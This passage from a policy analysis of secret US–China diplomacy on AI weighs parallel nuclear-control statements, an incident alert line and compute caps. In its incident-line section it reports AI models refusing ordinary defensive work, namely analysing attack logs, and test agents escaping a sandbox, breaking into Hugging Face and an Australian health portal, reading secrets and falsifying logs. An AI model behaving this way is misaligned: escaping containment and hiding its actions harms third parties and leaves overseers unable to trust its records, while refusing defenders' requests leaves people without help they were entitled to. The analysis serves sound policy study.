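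Washington can also learn something from the rank of the official Beijing sends. China sent a vice minister to the first AI safety summit, in Britain in 2023, and a vice premier to the one in Paris in 2025. Sheehan links the difference partly to Chinese leaders' belief that Britain had invited them at the last minute. An American envoy would probably get to meet Cai rather than a vice minister only if Xi thought the envoy was as close to Trump as Cai is to Xi.

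### A personal president with a divided government

Trump's diplomacy is personal too. Bessent said in his November speech that he had set up the dialogue "at President Trump's direction", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Xi greeted Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, a courtesy he had shown no other foreign leader. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Xi is being warm because Beijing sees splits within the administration behind the latest chip curbs, and so has more reason to protect its relationship with the president (*Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times).

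Those splits weaken an American envoy. When Trump met Xi, Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside him, and officials from both their departments had helped draft the new curbs. Bessent was therefore negotiating on AI while his own staff worked on the measures the Chinese most resented. He doesn't run the Commerce Department, which licenses chips, or the Pentagon, which would have to carry out any promise about weapons. Kissinger could ignore Rogers because the State Department didn't build missiles. If an envoy hid a chip deal from the Commerce Department, the deal would depend on whether Trump was willing to overrule the department when the first licence application arrived.

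Congress is a more serious obstacle, and the Democrats will control the new one when it meets in January 2027. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Bloomberg that the Democrats are signalling a push for strict controls on advanced chips. The current trade truce also runs out on 10 January. In Putnam's terms, the midterm elections shrank the American win-set. Trump can now say more convincingly that he has nothing further to give, but he could carry out fewer deals.

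Chinese analysts recognise the problem. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University warned against letting relations become "hostage" to domestic politics. He also told Bloomberg that summits would not substantially change the relationship, an unusually frank remark in the week Xi was hosting one.

### After January 2029

The Constitution bars Trump from another term, so his part in any understanding ends on 20 January 2029. Under American law, his successor can keep or abandon his informal promises. Obama made the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment, without asking the Senate to approve it as a treaty. Trump left it in 2018, although international inspectors had found that Iran was complying.

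A secret written deal may also have to be reported to Congress. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the executive to report binding international agreements, and lawmakers passed it partly because presidents had concealed some. Since 2023 it has also covered important non-binding documents, except those that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies make under their own powers. An unwritten political understanding like the one in Shenzhen probably does not have to be reported. But it leaves the next president with no agreed text to honour, only Bessent's three versions of the promise and China's more general one.

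The end of Trump's term can weaken a deal long in advance. As an illustration, suppose that each half-year in which both sides keep an agreement is worth 1 to China, and that cheating brings a single gain of 2 but ends the agreement. In January 2027 four half-years remain, so keeping the agreement is worth 4 and cheating is worth 2. By the middle of 2028 one half-year remains, and cheating is worth more. If both sides can foresee this, neither expects the agreement to last until then, which lowers its remaining value and makes cheating worthwhile sooner. The same reasoning then applies to earlier dates, and the agreement could collapse. But even a one-in-four chance that the next president will keep the agreement for a full term of eight half-years adds 2 to its expected value, so cheating brings no advantage at any point before the inauguration.

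So Xi's confidence in the next president matters almost as much as his friendship with this one. Nixon's dealings with China show which commitments can outlast a president. Kissinger and Zhou drafted much of the Shanghai Communiqué in private in October 1971, and Nixon published it on his trip the following February. Although it was not a treaty, later presidents of both parties have accepted it as a foundation of relations with China. Nixon also privately promised to establish diplomatic relations early in his second term, but that promise lapsed when he left office, and recognition came only in 1979, under Jimmy Carter. The communiqué lasted because it was public, so later presidents knew what it contained, and because they could see a use for it.

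Of the AI promises, the one to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons looks the most durable. The Pentagon made it American policy in 2022, two years before Lima, and a new president would have no obvious reason to reverse it. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither government made its restraint depend on the other's. Such parallel statements are easy to keep because they require so little. A working incident line could also last if the officials who staff it stay in their posts and have used it often enough to value it.

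An exchange of chips for restraint would hold up poorly over time. The next president could stop the licences on his first day, and Xi would know it. China would keep the chips it had already received but would no longer get anything in return for limiting its labs. Both governments would do better with a trade that they completed before 2029, such as a fixed number of chips for a fixed series of tests.

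The calm may also outlast the friendship. In NCAFP's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), Amanda Hsiao of the consultancy Eurasia Group calls it a "tactical truce" that arose because each government found in 2025 that it could hurt the other's economy. The next US president will face the same Chinese hold over critical minerals.

A back channel that depends on Xi also has a time limit. Xi, who is 73, abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018, took a third term as party leader in 2022, and probably wants a fourth in 2027. He offers more continuity than any American president can, but he has named no successor, and nobody knows whether the next leader would keep his promises. China's opening to America continued after Mao's death because Deng wanted it too.

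The political calendars in both countries leave little time for negotiation. The Party Congress will occupy Beijing in the autumn of 2027, much as the Soviet Party Congress delayed Dobrynin's answer in 1971, and the American presidential campaign will fill 2028. Envoys who want an agreement to have a track record by January 2029 would need to finish most of their bargaining by the summer of 2027.

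## Which AI agreements a secret channel could carry

Envoys who have to finish by the summer of 2027 should choose an agreement that suits secret talks. The two leaders could each announce a policy on AI, or their governments could agree to warn each other of accidents or to limit what their countries' labs build. How well secrecy suits each agreement depends on who must know about it, who must act on it and what must be checked.

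| Agreement | Who must know | Who must act | What somebody must check | When secrecy has to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel statement | Leaders, envoys, a few defence officials | The armed forces | Nothing, since neither promise depends on the other | When the leaders speak |
| Incident line | Duty officers, labs, operators of important networks | Labs, regulators, duty officers | Whether an intrusion was an accident | Before the line opens |
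| Limit on frontier development | Labs, inspectors, legislators | Labs | Who is training what, and where | When the envoys start to discuss numbers |

### A parallel statement

MacCarthy and Schonander point out that Biden and Xi's governments negotiated only the timing and setting of their 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, because each side already thought the policy was a good idea. The statement didn't require labs to change their models or inspectors to visit sites, so ten people could prepare another like it in secret.

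Envoys would spend most of their time on wording. Bessent's and Xi's accounts of the Shenzhen promise differ too much for an officer to know what it forbids. Neither government has said, for example, whether it counts as human control if a computer picks a target and gives an officer twenty seconds to object. Answering would reveal something about how its forces plan to fight. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army wants AI to help it decide faster than its adversaries. Without clear limits on which decisions stay with people, he said, commanders could come to rely on a machine's recommendations under the pressure of war. Envoys could discuss such questions privately and publish only the sentence they agreed on.

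Sun, the Tsinghua scholar, has a more ambitious plan for the nuclear promise. The two sides would divide weapon systems and conflict scenarios into steps, from deployment to the decision to fire, and identify the danger that AI adds at each one. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic, so they would have to find red lines acceptable to both. Officers who understand the warning systems would have to take part, so more people would know about the secret channel.

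Sun advises against rushing into detailed military talks. He would first extend the principle to other strategic weapons, and let Track Two scholars discuss which ones it should cover. He also wants Britain, France and Russia to adopt it, but asking them would end the secrecy. There isn't time for any of this before the December summit in Miami, but two envoys might still have time to choose one of Bessent's three versions and persuade Xi to repeat it.

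### An agent in a hospital

The proposed incident line was public from the start. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it in detail on 21 September, the morning after Bessent proposed it to Chinese officials in Manhattan and before Beijing had said whether it would accept. Seven weeks later, Bessent still gave no start date and did not explain how alerts would work, according to *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (EconoTimes, 2026). Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, told AFP that the real questions are what counts as an incident and "who sits at each end", The Straits Times reported.

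Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the line would probably deal with serious harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. Suppose an American lab tests an agent, a program that carries out online tasks by itself, by asking it to compare what hospitals pay for drugs. On a Saturday night, the agent reaches a login page at a hospital in Chengdu, bypasses it, and crashes the system that schedules surgeries.

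A hospital attacked by escaped AI agents would be the first to notice, but its engineers would probably not know who had broken in. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a test meant to keep them off the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They got out through a flaw in a piece of software called Artifactory, then ran the main attack from a badly secured program that a customer of another company, Modal, was running on Modal's servers (Fortune, 2026). A hospital attacked in this way would see traffic from a rented server with no obvious link to an American lab.

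According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. Ten days after the weekend of the attack, according to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI told Hugging Face whose agents were responsible. On 19 July the agents found another weakness, in a machine underneath their test environment.

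Unlike Hugging Face, which knew that someone had attacked it, the Australian government did not notice that an OpenAI agent had entered a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister released to parliament in November. The table adds dates from Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* and WSVN's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*.

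| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for tip-offs from the public | 84 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the Australian Cyber Security Centre | 89 |
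| 19 September | The prime minister's office has heard | 93 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 96 |

The government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until that briefing. A perfect line of communication between the two governments could have shortened the delay by twelve days at most, because the other 84 days passed before OpenAI told anyone in Australia. For up to 55 of those 84 days, OpenAI itself did not know.

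In the hospital example, Beijing would probably learn about the intrusion long before Washington. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require operators of important networks to report serious breaches within hours. No federal rule requires an American lab to report its own agent's intrusion to Washington, and the deadlines in California and New York are for reports to state officials. Triolo, the technology analyst, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that make large AI companies report serious incidents. Until those systems exist, the line would be most useful for questions. A Chinese duty officer could send the attacker's addresses to Washington, and American officials could ask half a dozen labs to search their records that night.

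The two governments would also have to agree on what triggers a message. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to a website or other online resource in the other country. The Australian breach would count under that rule but not under one like Chan's, because the portal held aggregate figures and no personal data. Triolo's lower threshold could produce a great many alerts, since OpenAI found the Australian breach in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A sensible compromise would be a written notice for every confirmed intrusion and a telephone call when a hospital, power grid or bank stops working. Melanie Sisson of Brookings says the leaders should hear quickly if an incident touches nuclear command or similarly critical systems.

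OpenAI attributed its delay in telling Australia to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Hugging Face instead announced the incident first and gave details later. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recounts that the company's first announcement mentioned limited internal data and some credentials, that it published a much fuller account on 27 July, and that it corrected a claim about third parties three days later. Dubach thinks the first announcement was right to be so cautious. Governments that distrust each other can mistake a correction for a changed story, so a first alert should state that it is provisional.

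Neither Bessent nor He Lifeng would be the right person to answer a call at three in the morning in Chengdu. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff in existing safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. In China, the natural place for them is the national computer emergency team, which the internet regulator oversees. The American side would need engineers with suitable tools. Tom's Hardware reports that when Hugging Face asked two Anthropic models to analyse the attackers' logs, both refused because the logs contained real attack commands, so the company used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open model, instead.

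Washington would then have to convince Beijing that the intrusion was an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, wrote in November that it is unclear how either government could do this. The lab could hand over the agent's instructions and a log of its actions, which should show that somebody had asked about drug prices. But the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. OpenAI (2026) brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to check what its models had done, but Chinese officials would be slow to trust American reviewers' account of an American lab.

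Disclosing the flaw that let the agent in would be better evidence that the break-in was unintended. OpenAI told the Australians which vulnerability its agent had found. An intelligence service that had broken into the hospital on purpose would want to keep the flaw secret, because the hospital would fix it once told. An honest lab would lose almost nothing by disclosing it. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a spy might have other ways in.

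A prompt warning is also evidence that an intrusion was an accident. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese officials think an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack, and that Washington warns them within a day of 60% of accidents but also sends a false warning as cover for 10% of attacks. A warning then raises their estimate of the chance of an accident from 50% to about 86% (0.3/0.35), and silence lowers it to about 31% (0.2/0.65). But if labs are so slow that Washington can warn in time about only 10% of accidents, the estimate stays at 50% either way. Once the channel exists, Beijing may also take a slow warning as a sign that the intrusion was deliberate.

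### Why the line has to be public

The United States and the Soviet Union made an agreement of this kind in September 1971, while Kissinger's back channel was at its busiest. They promised to tell each other immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The official SALT delegations had worked on the text, and William Rogers, whom Nixon had kept out of the secret talks, signed it for the United States. The people who handle the weapons have to know about an agreement on accidents, so there was little point in hiding it.

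An AI line has to reach even more people, including a lab's security staff and a hospital's engineers, who must know whom to tell. OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox that Services Australia checked once a day and that also received hoaxes. The line also needs staff at all hours, and because a week has 168 hours, each post takes at least five people to fill. Keeping a duty officer, an engineer and an interpreter available in each capital would therefore take at least thirty people, and in the illustrative leak model a group that size was more likely than not to be exposed within six months. If a newspaper then reported that the two governments had privately settled a breach of patients' records, both would seem to have been protecting a company.

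The duty officers' messages to each other can stay confidential. Triolo thinks the line could survive periods of tension, depending on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. The two governments would also need to agree on who may announce an incident and when, since Australian officials worried that OpenAI would publish before they were ready.

The Washington–Moscow hotline, which opened in 1963, shows the value of practice. It carried written messages, and operators tested it every hour. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, and American aircraft took off towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Soviet ships following the American fleet could watch where the aircraft went. In *Before the first AI crisis*,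 Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before an emergency.

Rehearsals would have to include incidents in both directions. Washington and Beijing could exchange mock alerts every month, such as one about a Chinese AI agent in an American hospital, and measure how long each took to reach someone who could answer.

### Calls that Beijing did not take

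China has had several lines to Washington and has often left them unanswered in a crisis. Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed on a hotline in 1998. When American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, Clinton tried to telephone Jiang to apologise, but Jiang did not take a call until 14 May. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials, who did not return his calls. Kurt Campbell, Biden's chief adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that earlier calls on the military hotline had in effect gone unanswered.

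In August 2022, after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, Chinese military leaders did not return calls from Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Austin called about the Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023, immediately after the US shot it down, and the Chinese defence ministry confirmed five days later that it had refused the call. That June the new defence minister, Li Shangfu, declined to meet Austin in Singapore while American sanctions on him remained in force. Austin did not speak to a Chinese defence minister again until April 2024.

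China has reasons for these silences besides punishing Washington. The officer on duty has no authority to speak until the leadership agrees on a position, and Chinese officers have argued that hotlines make Americans bolder, as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed.

In the hospital example, Beijing would have a stronger motive to answer, because it would need information that only Washington could provide. But China was the injured party in 1999 too, and Jiang still waited a week. Beijing is more likely to stay silent if a Chinese agent breaks into an American hospital, since it would then owe the explanation, as it did over the balloon.

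This habit would do less harm to a line for written notices between engineers than to a telephone line between ministers. A message can arrive even if nobody is allowed to reply, and the engineers who read it can still disconnect a server. The leaders also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but a military line would depend on the same commanders who declined Austin's calls.

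A secret channel could help when the public line fails, as Cui Tiankai's trip did after the balloon crisis. An envoy who knew the other side well could take the lab's evidence to someone close to Xi and bring back a private answer while the two governments were still accusing each other in public. He might need days to arrange a meeting, so he could not replace the duty officers.

### A mutual limit on frontier development

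On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging leading labs to slow down so that safety research could catch up. He proposed outside evaluators, regulatory standards in democracies and, eventually, global coordination. He wrote that pacing AI development globally would need China's cooperation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), he also warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet in six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down. On 23 September the heads of several major labs, including Altman, asked the United Nations for regulation.

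In his essay, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment and to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", and the commerce ministry attacked it too. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricted China's access to computing power. Trump also played down the calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

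Xi might still accept a limit on some terms, despite the public rejection. Beijing may object to any slowdown, or only to one that comes with a ban on chips. A secret channel is very well suited to finding out which, because two envoys could ask and report back without telling anyone else, and neither government would lose much by asking.

A secret channel is poorly suited to working out the details of an agreement. Suppose the envoys agree in principle to cap the computing power that a lab may use to train one model, and that American labs can put 100 units into a single run while Chinese labs can manage 10. A cap of 20 would restrain only the Americans. A cap of 5 would restrain both, but the Americans would give up far more. If each side halved its largest run, the Americans would have 50 and the Chinese 5, and Chinese officials would say that the agreement had frozen their country in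 second place. The cap would also need regular revision, because engineers learn to train better models with the same computing power. Envoys cannot settle these questions without people from the labs, and soon too many people would be involved to keep the talks secret.

Washington would then need a way to make the companies comply, since export controls don't cover training. Labs could agree among themselves to slow down, but antitrust law generally forbids competitors from jointly restricting output. The Defense Production Act gives companies an antitrust defence when they cooperate under a government-sponsored agreement. But officials have to publish notices about such agreements, so this route would reveal the arrangement before it took effect.

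A statute would be firmer but would take longer. Some members of Congress want one. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for lawmakers to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA. Others would see a joint limit as favouring Beijing. Both groups would want to know how to verify that Chinese labs had stopped, which involves sending inspectors to data centres. Neither government could sensibly order its labs to pause before those inspectors were ready.

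So secrecy would have to end when the envoys moved from agreeing on a cap in principle to negotiating its size. Trump and Xi could use the SALT announcement of May 1971 as a model and promise to negotiate a verified cap on the largest training runs by a set date. A freeze on training during the talks, like the one Kissinger sought on new missiles, could not stay hidden for long. Hundreds of engineers would see the work stop, and a company preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic is, would have to tell investors. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

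### The dispute over scope

American analysts disagree about which of these agreements the official dialogue should pursue. MacCarthy and Schonander want no bargaining, and they reject any trade of chips for limits on China's open models. Under their proposal, neither side would act only because the other had promised to. Technical experts from government agencies would meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce risks. They would cover a short list of risks: hacking; biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; and reliability failures, such as defective code that damages critical infrastructure.

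Triolo wants a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, the theft of models, and their use by third parties. On 14 July, two days before Hugging Face announced its breach, MacCarthy and Schonander wrote that this was more than the next phase of talks could reasonably achieve. Ten weeks later the two governments agreed on an incident line, so part of their objection no longer holds. But Washington and Beijing have still published no red lines, and MacCarthy and Schonander may be right about those.

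McGuire wants to go further, with agreements that would probably place some constraints on China's development of AI, and he would accept modest constraints on American capabilities. He also told a panel that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence, which is close to what MacCarthy and Schonander want. They allow that red lines might come later, once the two sides have restored a minimum of trust. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to attempt first.

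A secret channel would help least with exchanging technical practices. Experts need their agencies' permission to share test methods, and they would be freer to talk in an announced meeting with a confidential record. A secret envoy could still help beforehand by settling which subjects each side would refuse to discuss, as one could have done for the Geneva delegations in 2024.

A secret channel would help most with Triolo's red lines. If Xi publicly declared that he would treat any AI intrusion into a military network as an attack, he would find it hard to back down after an accident. In private, his envoy could say which systems mattered most and how long Beijing would wait for an explanation. The labs have to know where the lines are, or their AI agents will cross them. But Washington could tell every lab to keep its agents out of foreign military networks without mentioning that a Chinese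 envoy had asked for it.

Washington and Beijing could use a secret channel to find out whether any bargain on McGuire's constraints is possible. Chips are the obvious thing for Beijing to ask for in return, but McGuire, like MacCarthy and Schonander, wants to keep export controls out of the dialogue. If the official talks follow their advice, a US envoy could make an offer on chips only elsewhere, and would be working against the policy his own government was defending in public.
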